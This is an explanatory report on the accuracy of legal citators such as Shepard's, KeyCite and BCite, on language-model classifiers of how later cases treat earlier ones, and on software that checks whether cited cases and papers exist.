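An index built from citations cannot connect a later opinion to an earlier one it never cites, even if the two come from the same court and contradict each other. Filevine's software also searches for opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite the passage being checked, and uses language models to pick out conflicts.

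### Cases that relied on *Chevron*

*Loper Bright* had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, counted at least 70 Supreme Court decisions upholding an agency's reading of a statute under *Chevron*, and lower courts had applied *Chevron* thousands of times. *Loper Bright* cites few of these cases, so a citator that records only direct citations would add nothing to the entries for the rest.

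Citators usually detect indirect damage of this kind only when a third court mentions it. *Brandenburger v. Thompson* (1974) was one of several appeals court decisions that let judges award legal fees to people whose lawsuits enforced an important public policy. The Supreme Court rejected that practice for federal courts the following year in *Alyeska Pipeline*. A trial court then listed *Brandenburger* among the decisions that had allowed such awards, and noted that the Supreme Court had disapproved them in *Alyeska*. Because of that passage, Shepard's labelled *Brandenburger* "questioned by", which Kirschenfeld judged correct. KeyCite labelled it "disagreed with by", which he judged wrong because the trial court had only reported what the Supreme Court had done.

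In 2018, Westlaw introduced KeyCite Overruling Risk, an orange symbol for a case that no court has yet called invalid but that appears to rely on an overruled or otherwise invalid decision. The flag improves recall, but a case that relies on a bad decision is not always bad law itself. In overruling *Chevron*, the *Loper Bright* majority wrote that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that had found particular agency actions lawful under *Chevron*, and that reliance on *Chevron* would not be enough on its own to justify overruling them.

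A citator's flag should therefore depend on what the older case decided. *National Cable v. Brand X* (2005) upheld the Federal Communications Commission's classification of cable internet service, and that holding remains precedent. *Brand X* also held that an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute could displace a court's earlier reading. That rule made sense only if courts had to defer to agencies, and the majority in *Loper Bright* criticised it without declaring it overruled. Other decisions applied *Chevron* without reaching the question of deference. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court found that Congress had clearly denied the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, so *Loper Bright* does not weaken that decision.

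A red flag on all these cases would cause many false alarms, while no flag would hide the damage to the second rule in *Brand X*. An orange warning seems the best available signal, if it names the affected point and explains what *Loper Bright* preserved. Someone still has to compare that point with the claim the brief cites the case to support.

### How often the labels are wrong

For the New Jersey test, the librarian searched Westlaw for the phrase "we disapprove" and compiled 30 New Jersey cases that a later case had disapproved at least in part. These should have been easy for the citators because the later judges had stated their disapproval in plain words.

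NJLLA reports that Shepard's showed the negative treatment of 29 of the 30 cases, labelling 27 overruled and two criticised. Shepard's listed the last, *Cureton v. Eley*, only as "cited by" the case that disapproved it. KeyCite gave 27 cases a red flag and two a yellow flag, labelling those two distinguished. KeyCite recorded the overruling of the remaining case, *D.Y.F.S. v. R.G.*, as an ordinary citation, but still gave it a red flag because a third court had noted the overruling.

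BCite did far worse. It gave six of the cases a red symbol, three a yellow one and three the blue symbol for "distinguished". For the other 18, it labelled the disapproving case "discussed" and showed it as positive treatment. When the librarian checked BCite again on 23 August 2011, seven more labels had become negative, but one had moved from yellow to positive. These results are fifteen years old and come from a single state.

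Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published a larger test in 2018 that also covered milder treatments. He started with 73 published decisions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, issued in January 1984. He then collected every later case that at least one of the three citators had labelled as treating one of these decisions negatively. This gave him 357 pairs of cited and citing cases, and he read the citing opinions to judge the labels.

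All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs (15%), and agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40 (11%). Filevine quotes Hellyer as concluding that a lawyer's results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using".

Two competent lawyers may describe the same passage differently, so disagreement does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. Hellyer allowed for this by accepting more than one label where several were reasonable and by setting aside ambiguous pairs. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which reused his annotations to test language models, had 329 pairs left after that exclusion. Hellyer also showed his results to the three publishers before publication and answered their criticisms in the article. He told readers who still thought the labels a matter of opinion that the citators present them as fact,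 and that the labels are of little use if the disagreements have no right answer.

He then counted a failure whenever a citator left out the citing case, labelled it as positive or neutral, or marked the treatment as negative but described it incorrectly. Legal Tech Monitor gives the failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. The sample could not include negative treatments that all three had missed, so the true rates may be higher.

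Hellyer's sample was made up largely of treatments subtler than overruling, so these rates do not mean that Shepard's misses a third of all overrulings. Demir and Canbaz obtained the text of the citing opinion for 239 of Hellyer's pairs, and the correct labels included "distinguished" in 132 of them. Thirty involved an overruling, a reversal or a later court's recognition that the cited case had lost its force. Another ten were neutral citations that a citator had wrongly called negative. This mix helps explain the gap between Hellyer's results and those from New Jersey, where Shepard's did very well at flagging disapproval that judges had announced.

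Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2019, writes that the omitted citing cases were unpublished decisions, which may matter less to lawyers. But all three citators had more trouble describing how a citing case treated the earlier decision than finding the citing case, and some of those errors were serious. The sample included four decisions that the US Supreme Court had later overruled. Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one mislabelled three. A lawyer who saw one of these decisions labelled "distinguished" would have had little reason to suspect that it had been overruled.

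Hellyer also found that one wrong label could lead to others. Citators have a separate label, "overruling recognised by", for a court that notes an overruling by another court, and the 239 pairs include 18 of these and six direct overrulings. An editor who reads a passing remark about an old case may rely on the citator's existing entry for it. If that entry is labelled "distinguished", the editor has less reason to see that the remark refers to an overruling. Later entries can also make up for an earlier mistake, as happened with *D.Y.F.S. v. R.G.* in KeyCite.

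Kirschenfeld looked more closely at the wording of the labels, using 116 cases that had a yellow flag in KeyCite because of later cases in other disputes. For 31 of them, KeyCite and Shepard's listed the same citing case as the most negative. The two used identical or nearly identical labels for 14 of the 31, so he read the opinions for the other 17. Shepard's label was accurate in 11 of these and KeyCite's in nine, while both were wrong in two. The citators had disagreed on all 17, so the error rate across all entries should be lower. Westlaw did not define its phrases, so he had to judge KeyCite by definitions he wrote himself. When he checked 19 further cases against Shepard's own definitions, 14 of the labels were accurate.

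One of his cases suggests that a simple program can sometimes find what the major citators miss. The most negative entry for *Mulhall v. Advance Security* (1994) was "declined to follow" in KeyCite and "criticised" in Shepard's, and both services marked the case yellow. Bad Law Bot, a program from the legal research company Fastcase, searched opinions for the standard phrases that lawyers use to report what has happened to a case. It found an opinion noting that *Manders v. Lee* (2003) had overruled *Mulhall* on another point.

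### Comparisons by companies that sell citators

The most recent comparisons come from companies with a product to sell. In June 2026, LexisNexis searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" and took the first 1,000 cases that appeared in both databases. It reports that 98.7% had a signal in Shepard's and 22.7% had a flag in KeyCite, and presents the difference as an advantage for Shepard's.

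Almost all of the difference comes from signals that KeyCite does not offer. Shepard's gave 47.6% of the cases a blue signal for analysis and 24.5% a green one for positive treatment. The shares with a red signal were nearly equal, at 2.6% in Shepard's and 2.4% in KeyCite, but the 26 red cases in Shepard's and the 24 in KeyCite may not be the same cases. LexisNexis compared the colours and did not report whether either service's signals matched what the courts had written.

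Filevine's product manager searched Westlaw and Lexis for reported opinions that had treated a single case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, negatively. He found 28 on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. He presented this as evidence that a lawyer with only one of the services could miss important opinions. That may be true, but a longer list can also result from a looser rule about what counts as negative. Someone would have to read the opinions, as Hellyer did, to decide between the two explanations.

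## Language models that classify how later cases treat earlier ones

Reading opinions is the slow and expensive part of running a citator, and developers have begun to use language models for some of it. The model receives the name of an earlier case and the text of a later opinion that cites it, and returns the treatment, such as overruled, criticised or distinguished. Older programs such as Bad Law Bot searched for set phrases, but a language model might also recognise an overruling that the judges put in their own words, as they did in *Brown*.

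### From an opinion to a flag

Software first has to find every mention of the earlier case. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, uses Eyecite, a free program it developed with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. Eyecite recognises full citations, short forms such as "531 U.S., at 99", and the back-references "supra" and "id.". A case name on its own is harder to identify because many cases have similar names, yet judges often use only the name in the sentence that matters most. In *Loper Bright*, for example, the Court wrote "*Chevron* is overruled" without giving a volume or page.

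The next step is to choose how much of the opinion the model reads. Gao explains in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* that the Free Law Project sends the model the six sentences before and after each mention of the earlier case. The project also tells the model whether the passage comes from the lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent, because a separate opinion may state openly what the lead opinion left unclear. Short excerpts keep processing costs low, but they can leave out the decisive words. Demir and Canbaz found citations whose treatment was clear only from a footnote.

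The model then classifies the passage. The Free Law Project's prompt defines terms such as "overruling", lists the names the opinion may use for the earlier case, and gives worked examples. It also includes instructions for the model to reason in steps, repeat the case names to avoid confusing similar ones, and rate its own confidence.

Finally, the citator combines the labels from all the citing cases. If the most serious label sets the flag, as it generally does in the commercial citators, even a small error rate can put false flags on heavily cited cases. Suppose a program wrongly reports an overruling for one ordinary citation in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A case that was never overruled but has 1,000 later citations then has a 63% chance of getting a red flag. Repetition also makes real overrulings easier to catch. If five later courts mention an overruling and the program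 recognises each mention 70% of the time, it will miss all five only 0.2% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so both figures are only rough guides.

Some false reports that a case was overruled are easy to detect, since a trial court, for example, cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The Free Law Project plans to add rules about which courts can overrule which, and to follow each case through its appeals.

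### Can a model recognise an overruling?

The Free Law Project began by testing whether a model could tell when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. Its dataset of about 1,000 records combined 149 overruled opinions from a list on Congress.gov with randomly chosen opinions that the Court had not overruled. The project tried more than fifteen models. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

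Gao reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90% and an F1 score above 80%. (F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.) Only Mistral Large had precision above 80%. Claude's precision must therefore have been between 67% and 80%, so between a fifth and a third of the cases it labeled overruled had not been overruled.

If the model's precision was 75%, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the good cases. That is fifty times the error rate in the example above. A citator that accepted every answer would put a red flag on almost any sound case with a hundred later citations. A model this accurate could still help choose which passages an editor should read.

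*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on full opinions instead of excerpts. The test used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The later opinions had a median length of about 17,600 words. When asked which case or cases the opinion overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct answer for 73.3% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71.2%. Some wrong answers named only one of two overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion only discussed. One of the weaker models answered that a 1914 opinion had overruled a case from 1925.

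Zhang and colleagues also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 75.4% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for only 42.4%. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times, although it had found the overruled case without help in most of the pairs, so the wording of the question evidently matters a great deal. The correct answer was always yes, so the test measured recall and could not show how often a model would report an overruling that had not happened.

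Accuracy was lower on older opinions. GPT-5 identified the overruled cases in 82.5% of the pairs in which the overruling dated from 1954 or later, but in only 35.3% of those from before 1882, a group of only 17 pairs. A citator needs to cover both periods, because a nineteenth-century overruling still applies.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had higher recall with short excerpts than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had with full opinions. This suggests that selecting the passage helps, but the two tests also used different prompts and cases, which could explain the difference in recall.

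### The full range of treatments

Most negative treatments are milder than overruling. Demir and Canbaz tested models on 239 pairs of cited and citing cases from Hellyer's study. They used 16 negative labels and one neutral label, and also sorted the labels into five groups. Where Hellyer had accepted more than one label, they counted an answer as correct if it matched any of them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on the five groups, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini had the highest on the fine labels, at 67.7%. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have classified 156 of the 239 relationships correctly, or 65%. On the fine labels, always answering "distinguished" would have scored about 55%, slightly better than Qwen3, the only open model in the test.

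Adding three worked examples to the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the fine labels almost unchanged and lowered GPT-5-mini's from 67.7% to 57.6%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results for the five groups show where it went wrong. The severity scores belong to a separate measure, explained below.

| Group | Severity score | Number of relationships | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | 5 | 30 | 84% | 70% |
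| Criticised or questioned | 4 | 49 | 79% | 55% |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | 156 | 95% | 80% |
| Conflict noted | 2 | 16 | 35% | 75% |
| Neutral | 1 | 10 | 33% | 50% |

The invalidated group matters most because it contains the overrulings and reversals. At 70% recall, the model missed about nine of its 30 examples. A few of these may not be real errors, because some relationships belong to two groups and an acceptable answer under one counts as a miss under the other. On the fine labels, GPT-5-mini recognised 13 of the 18 passages in which a court noted an earlier overruling, but only two of the six direct overrulings.

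Some mistakes came from misidentifying whom a court was criticising. In one later case, the court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly. The model classified this as narrowing *Kail* itself, although the court had cited the case neutrally. Other answers counted as errors are arguably correct. A bankruptcy court refused to follow *In re Matthews* because its rule led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model's label was "criticised or questioned" and the accepted label was "not followed", but both describe what the court did.

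Two limits of the test make it hard to predict how a working citator would perform. The sample includes only relationships that at least one commercial citator had marked as negative, so it contains just ten neutral citations, whereas neutral citations are very common in ordinary opinions. Demir and Canbaz also first describe the models' input as the paragraphs that discuss the cited case, but later as the full opinion. If the models received only those paragraphs, someone had already found the relevant passages for them.

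All the models date from 2025. Current models are much stronger and would probably score higher, but it is uncertain how much higher without a new run on the same data.

### Average Severity Error

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, although calling an overruled case neutral is much worse than confusing "criticised" with "questioned". Demir and Canbaz therefore gave each group a severity score from 1 to 5 and measured how far the model's answers were from the correct ones. They describe the measure in words. Written as a formula for N relationships, it is

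Average Severity Error = (1/N) × Σ |score of the model's answer − score of the correct answer|.

Suppose a model classifies four citations. It gets two right, labels an overruled case "distinguished" (an error of |3 − 5| = 2), and labels a distinguished case "criticised" (an error of |4 − 3| = 1). Its Average Severity Error is (0 + 0 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, compared with 0 for a perfect model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error on the five groups, at 0.393 steps per relationship. It classified 79.1% of the 239 relationships correctly, but accuracy does not measure how far off the wrong answers were. Its errors total about 94 steps across 50 wrong answers, so its average mistake was almost two steps.

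The measure gives the same two-point penalty for calling an overruled case distinguished as for calling a neutral citation distinguished, although the first mistake could lead a lawyer to rely on an overruled case and the second only adds some reading time. The scale also favors answers in the middle. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would never be more than two steps off, and would score at most about 0.61. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without examples in its prompt, scored 0.58. The order of the groups is debatable too, because a conflict between courts can threaten a precedent more than a decision that distinguishes it, yet the conflict gets a lower score. For a citator, recall on invalidated cases together with the false-alarm rate on neutral ones would be easier to act on.

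### The Free Law Project's open citator

Measuring false alarms requires a collection that includes ordinary citations. The Free Law Project has been building one with volunteers, mostly law librarians, practising lawyers and court clerks. Its call for help, Gao's *Contribute your Expert Knowledge*, asked them to go through an opinion's citations and identify how the court had treated each case.

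The treatments form a matrix, arranged by severity and by whether they are direct history, where both decisions belong to the same chain of appeals, or references in other cases. The matrix covers only negative treatments because the citator's purpose is to warn. Two further categories cover uncertain citations. "Ambiguous" is for citations on which the experts could not agree, and "unverifiable" is for those on which the model is unsure or cannot support its answer with evidence from the text. With the "unverifiable" category, a citator can send a difficult passage to a person instead of guessing.

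At least two people review each citation, and a third decides if they disagree. According to Gao's *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, by September 2025 the volunteers had worked through more than 180 Supreme Court cases containing over 7,600 citations. Nearly 4,000 of these citations had a final label. Work on the lower courts had only begun, and about 1,000 citations from federal cases and nearly 300 from state cases had received a first review. Results from the finished part will therefore apply mainly to Supreme Court opinions, but most lawyers also need to check lower-court decisions.

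Free Law Project promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) to complete and launch its citator in 2026. The citator was still unfinished on 17 November 2026, when Hicks wrote in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that the organisation was testing it against the volunteers' labels. Until it is ready, Hicks recommends using a commercial citator to find cases that courts have overturned or set aside.

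Even an accurate classifier cannot classify opinions it does not have. In August 2025 Demir and Canbaz could not get the citing opinion from CourtListener for 90 of Hellyer's 329 unambiguous relationships. Some of these opinions were not in the collection, and some had only a LexisNexis number, which CourtListener could not match to an opinion. A citator built on the same collection would have missed how those opinions treated earlier cases. The Free Law Project is scanning printed reports to fill such gaps.

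### Starting from a passage

Commercial developers are also building citators around language models. Legora, a Swedish legal AI company, plans an "AI-native citator" and is hiring a team of attorney-editors for the project, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*. Filevine already sells one, which it announced on 22 June and fully launched on 1 September (Filevine, 2026).

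The systems described so far classify each pair of cases once and store the result. Filevine's citator instead runs when a lawyer highlights the rule to be cited. It runs two searches. One follows the citation graph, the network of links from each opinion to the cases it cites. The other looks for similar reasoning by comparing the meaning of the passage with the text of later opinions. Language models then write a memo that rates how serious each conflict is and quotes the relevant passages.

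TechBuzz (2026) describes a demonstration in which a lawyer checks a passage from *Brinkerhoff v. Salt Lake City*, a 1962 Utah decision. The software lists *Cox v. Utah Mortgage and Loan Corp.* as working against the passage, although *Cox* never cites *Brinkerhoff*. A lawyer still has to judge whether such a result affects the earlier case. Two opinions may reason differently because their facts differ, or they may come from courts with no authority over each other. In either situation, neither opinion changes the other's status.

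This kind of search needs far more computing power. Filevine's product manager told TechBuzz that one analysis can take tens of thousands of calls to a language model, so checking every authority in a long brief this way could be expensive.

The published performance figures all come from Filevine. In its launch announcement, Filevine (2026) says that its citator caught all 14 "silent" negative treatments in a test, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. A negative treatment is silent when an opinion overrules an earlier holding without citing it. In July the company had told TechBuzz that in small internal tests the software found nearly all such overrulings, and about 94% of the ordinary overrulings on which Westlaw and Lexis agreed.

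Fourteen cases are too few to support a claim of near-perfect recall, because a tool that caught 81% of silent overrulings would still find all 14 about one time in twenty. Filevine also chose its July cases by looking for opinions in which a later court had stated that one earlier decision overruled another. If those opinions remained in the collection during the test, the software could have found the answer in them. They could also have led KeyCite or Shepard's to put a warning on the older case without linking it to the decision that overruled it. A lawyer would then have seen the warning, but Filevine might have counted a miss. The figures also leave out false alarms, which matter especially for a search that can return any opinion with similar reasoning.

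Legal Tech Monitor reported on the September launch of Filevine's citator but had not tested the software. Filevine's chief executive presents the citator as a future replacement for Westlaw and Lexis, but concedes in his letter that it "isn't perfect". The citator covers only American case law, so it cannot show that a legislature has amended the statute behind a holding.

Searching from a passage may also miss a reversal on a different issue, as Filevine's product manager acknowledged. He said the severity ratings are designed to show when a later court dealt with the case but not with the highlighted point. That helps only if the search returns the reversal. The company suggested highlighting the whole opinion or asking about reversals directly. A safer design would look up the case's direct history whatever passage the lawyer selects, because a reversal can remove the judgment's force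 even if the highlighted reasoning has never been questioned.

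## Checking that a cited source exists

A citator has no entry for an invented case or for a real case missing from its database, so an empty result does not prove that the case is invented. A citation checker has to deal with this problem before it can determine whether a source is still valid or supports a claim. Most checkers look for the source in six steps.

1. Extract the references. The software finds each citation in the text, or each entry in the list of references.
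2. Split each reference into fields, such as title, authors, journal and year, or case name, volume, page and court.
3. Look up any identifier. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers, and cases in printed reports have a volume and page.
4. Search by title if there is no identifier or it leads nowhere, and keep the closest results as candidates.
5. Compare each field of the reference with the same field in the candidate's record.
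6. Decide whether the fields agree well enough.

If a checker extracts a reference incorrectly, a real source can look invented, because a search for a garbled title finds nothing. Badalova and Mayr, who tested five checkers, list extraction errors among the main limits. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, measured the effect while building a checker called CiteTracer. A rule-based program read author names correctly in 85.6% of references on PDF pages, and the figure rose to 98.2% when a language model reread the same text. CiteTracer still classified 6.8% of real references as fabricated when it worked from PDFs, compared with 3.3% when it worked from files in which every field was already labelled.

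### Looking up a case by volume and page

American case citations suit this procedure because the volume and page number show where to find the case. CourtListener extracts citations with a program called Eyecite. To build it, its developers analysed more than 50 million citations from over two centuries and collected the abbreviations for every series of printed case reports they could find. CourtListener's lookup service, launched in 2024, runs Eyecite on a text and searches the database for each citation. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists five possible results.

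| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Found in the database | 576 U.S. 644 |
| 300 | Matches more than one case | 1 H. 150 |
| 400 | Looks like a citation, but no such series of reports is known | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | Correct form, but not found in the database | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | Over the limit, so not looked up | The 251st citation in one request |

The abbreviation "H." can stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of these have a case at volume 1, page 150. The service covers only cases, so statutes, law journals and short forms such as "id." need a separate check. Lissner reports in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* that the database held nearly ten million citations at launch. It now holds about 18 million.

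A successful lookup shows only that some case appears at the cited volume and page. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues created the citation "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338" by changing the name in a genuine one. The case at that location is *Cinel v. Connick*. The lookup service matches the volume, series and page, so it returns the record for *Cinel*, and a program that accepted every code 200 would pass the false citation. To catch it, the program must compare the name in the brief with the name in the record.

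A fabricated reference to a paper can also carry a real DOI or other identifier. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) discusses 100 fabricated references that a researcher had sorted by hand. In 4% of them, the main fault was a real identifier attached to a false reference.

### How similar two names must be

The comparison has to allow some variation, because the same case name can appear in different forms. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Checkers usually ignore capitals and punctuation, then convert the distance into a score:

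similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer string.

LawDroid, a legal technology company, offers a checker that looks up cases in CourtListener and requires the cited name to be at least 80% similar to the name listed there. In 2025 a reviewer for LawNext, a legal technology blog, tested it on a real appeal brief with a few invented citations added. The checker caught the invented ones, but it also rejected a real case, *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, because CourtListener spells out "United States Department of Justice". The checker reported a similarity of 71.7%. Without punctuation, the full name has 60 characters, counting spaces, and the abbreviated name needs 17 insertions to match it, which gives the same figure (1 − 17/60).

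The table compares this pair with the false citation from the Princeton benchmark and with two made-up names.

| Name in the brief | Name in the database | Distance | Longer length | Similarity | Same case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice | Detroit Free Press Inc. v. United States Department of Justice | 17 | 60 | 72% | Yes |
| Boone v. Vinson | Cinel v. Connick | 10 | 15 | 33% | No |
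| Smith v. Jones | Smith v. James | 2 | 13 | 85% | No |

A threshold of 80% gets two of the three pairs wrong, because it rejects the true Detroit match and accepts the false Smith match. No threshold gets all three right, because the Smith match scores higher than the Detroit match. Expanding standard abbreviations before comparing the names fixes this. The two Detroit names become identical, and a threshold of 90% then sorts all three pairs correctly, although it will also reject some short names with a harmless typing error.

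### Matching papers against scholarly databases

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a free checker of the same name that searches three large databases. Crossref holds the records that publishers supply when they register DOIs and covers more than 140 million works. Semantic Scholar indexes more than 200 million papers and is strong in computer science and biomedicine. OpenAlex combines records from Crossref, PubMed and other collections and has the broadest coverage, but its records vary in quality.

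CheckIfExist takes up to three candidates from Crossref, and searches Semantic Scholar if Crossref returns none. If the best candidate scores below 70 out of 100, or any field does not match, the program also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. It flags a name as possibly fabricated if it appears in the reference but in none of the records.

The rule for combining the fields matters as much as the similarity measure. When the title matches well but the authors don't, CheckIfExist calculates

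confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score).

A real title with entirely invented authors therefore gets 100 − 50 = 50, and penalties for the suspect names lower the score further. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) used a different rule to check 69,557 references from ten models. The title counted for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each, and a score of 80 or more confirmed the reference. A reference with the right title and year but entirely invented authors scores exactly 80 and passes. This is a serious gap because models often get a real paper's authors wrong.

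Abbonato set CheckIfExist's thresholds and penalties by trying them on valid and invented references, but published no accuracy figures for the tool, so it is unclear how often its stricter treatment of authors causes false alarms.

### Letting a language model compare the records

Formulas like these have trouble telling an acceptable variation from an error. Several newer checkers search databases for possible matches, then use language models to compare them with the reference.

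*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches arXiv, a large archive of preprints, then the three databases above, and finally the web. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the reference with the best candidate and scores the match from 0 to 10. A score of 7.25 or more means an exact match. A score from 1.25 up to 7.25 means a minor error, where the paper is real but some details are wrong. Anything lower means a major error, where no such paper exists. Khajavi and colleagues chose the two cut-offs using 190 physics references and tested the system on 792 others.

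The comparison step is important because a search for an invented paper often returns a real one. The full set of 982 references included 326 fabrications, but the search returned nothing only 195 times. So for at least 131 fabrications, the system found a real paper and had to recognise that it was the wrong one. An identifier or web search sometimes leads to a paper with a very different title, which is the scholarly version of the *Boone v. Vinson* problem. When this happens, a second call to the model reviews the first verdict. Without this review, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.9%.

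CiteTracer gives more detailed verdicts. Three of its 12 codes are for real references: exact matches, differences in format, and shortened author lists. Six identify a wrong title, author list, venue, year, identifier or minor detail such as a page range, and the last three mark references that a person should check. These codes let a user correct a wrong year in seconds, without having to work out whether "fake" means a typing error or an invented paper. CiteTracer first compares the fields using fixed rules, and if every field matches, it accepts the reference without calling a model.

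*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five agents. One extracts the references, one looks for them among references the system has already verified, one searches the web, one searches scholarly sources such as Google Scholar, and one uses the evidence to classify each reference as either real or fake. To save time, the system accepts a reference without further search if its overall similarity to a verified one exceeds 0.92, but a reference with one altered author might be similar enough to the genuine version to pass.

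The main results are as follows, counting only a verdict of "fabricated" or "fake" as a flag.

| Checker | Test references | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | No published test | – | – | – |
| CiteCheck | 792, partly altered by a model | 88.9% | – | – |
| CiteTracer, labelled files | 2,450, partly altered by a model | 97.6% | 99.8% | 3.3% |
| CiteTracer, PDFs | 2,392 of the same references | 96.1% | 99.8% | 6.8% |
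| CiteAudit, generated set | 6,086, partly altered by models | 96.6% | 97.1% | 3.8% |
| CiteAudit, real-world set | 3,356 from actual manuscripts | 94.9% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks differ. CiteCheck has to separate minor errors from both exact matches and fabrications, which CiteAudit does not have to do. That distinction accounts for most of CiteCheck's difficulty. Its F1 score was 98.3% for fabrications but only 81.7% for minor errors.

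Tests on altered references can also be too easy. When Shi and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, it wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set but 48% of those in the real-world set (1,379 of 2,889). References in actual manuscripts are messier and often incomplete. CiteAudit performed much better, but its precision still fell from 94.7% to 74.9%, mostly because fabrications made up 41% of the generated set and only 14% of the real-world set.

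Li and colleagues also tried CiteTracer on 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. It classified 929 as fabricated and marked the other 28 for a person to check. The set contained no genuine references, so the test could not measure false alarms. The set also included only fabrications the conference organisers had already noticed, which may be the more obvious ones. The references CiteTracer caught had more than two wrong fields on average.

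### Judging a reference by its text alone

CiteCheck's search took an average of 6.3 seconds for an accurate reference and 13 seconds for a fabricated one, because the program often had to try every source for a fabricated reference. Naser tested whether a classifier could sort references without any search, using only 27 features of their text, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and whether a DOI is present. References that Naser had confirmed in a database were more likely to include "et al." than the others (22% against 5%) and had slightly more authors.

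Naser reports the results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen bad reference a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two bad references score 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The bad reference scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a bad reference with a good one, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

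The classifier reached an AUC of 0.876 when its training data included references from all ten models. To test it on an unfamiliar model, Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, repeating this for each model. The average AUC fell to 0.834, with individual results ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the user chooses, so the AUC alone does not give it.

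The labels are a more serious problem. Naser counted every reference that scored below 80 in the database search as hallucinated, and 58% of these had scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 references from that band and found that 71 were real. It also checked 75 with lower scores and found that 8 were real. More than half of the references the classifier learned to flag were therefore probably real papers that had narrowly missed the threshold. The AUC measures how well the classifier predicts a failed database match, not how well it predicts fabrication.

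Naser proposes the classifier as a first filter that could cut database searches by an estimated 40–60%. It might help decide which references to check first. But it doesn't compare references with any outside record, so it cannot confirm that a source exists, and any fabricated reference it passes would skip the database search.

### Real sources that the database lacks

The central weakness of the checkers that do search is that a citation missing from a database isn't necessarily fabricated. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from real appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which those companies assign to decisions in their own databases, including many that never appear in printed reports.

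The test set of the Princeton benchmark included 129 of these genuine but missing citations, so every flag on one of them was a false alarm. Each model could search CourtListener and the web.

| Model | Genuine citations flagged, out of 129 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85 | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 51.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56 | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 24.0% |

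The weaker models tended to treat a failed lookup as proof of fabrication, while GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere. For example, CourtListener had no record of "1996 WL 451054", which a brief had cited for a case called *Evans*. GPT-5 searched the web and found a court document, hosted by a University of Michigan archive, that gave the same number and the name Joy Evans. It confirmed the citation but left open whether the case supported the brief's claim. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 verified some of the 129 in this way, but they give two different counts, 24 and 41. It left many others undecided or never checked them. Newer models would probably search more persistently, but they still couldn't check records they can't access.

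LawDroid's checker had the same problem in the 2025 review. It marked real cases with only a Westlaw number as invalid and showed the same message as for invented cases. The reviewer accepted this, preferring a checker that erred on the side of caution. That is reasonable for a lawyer checking one brief, who can look up a handful of flagged cases. A court clerk screening hundreds of briefs would face far more false alarms and might stop reading the flags.

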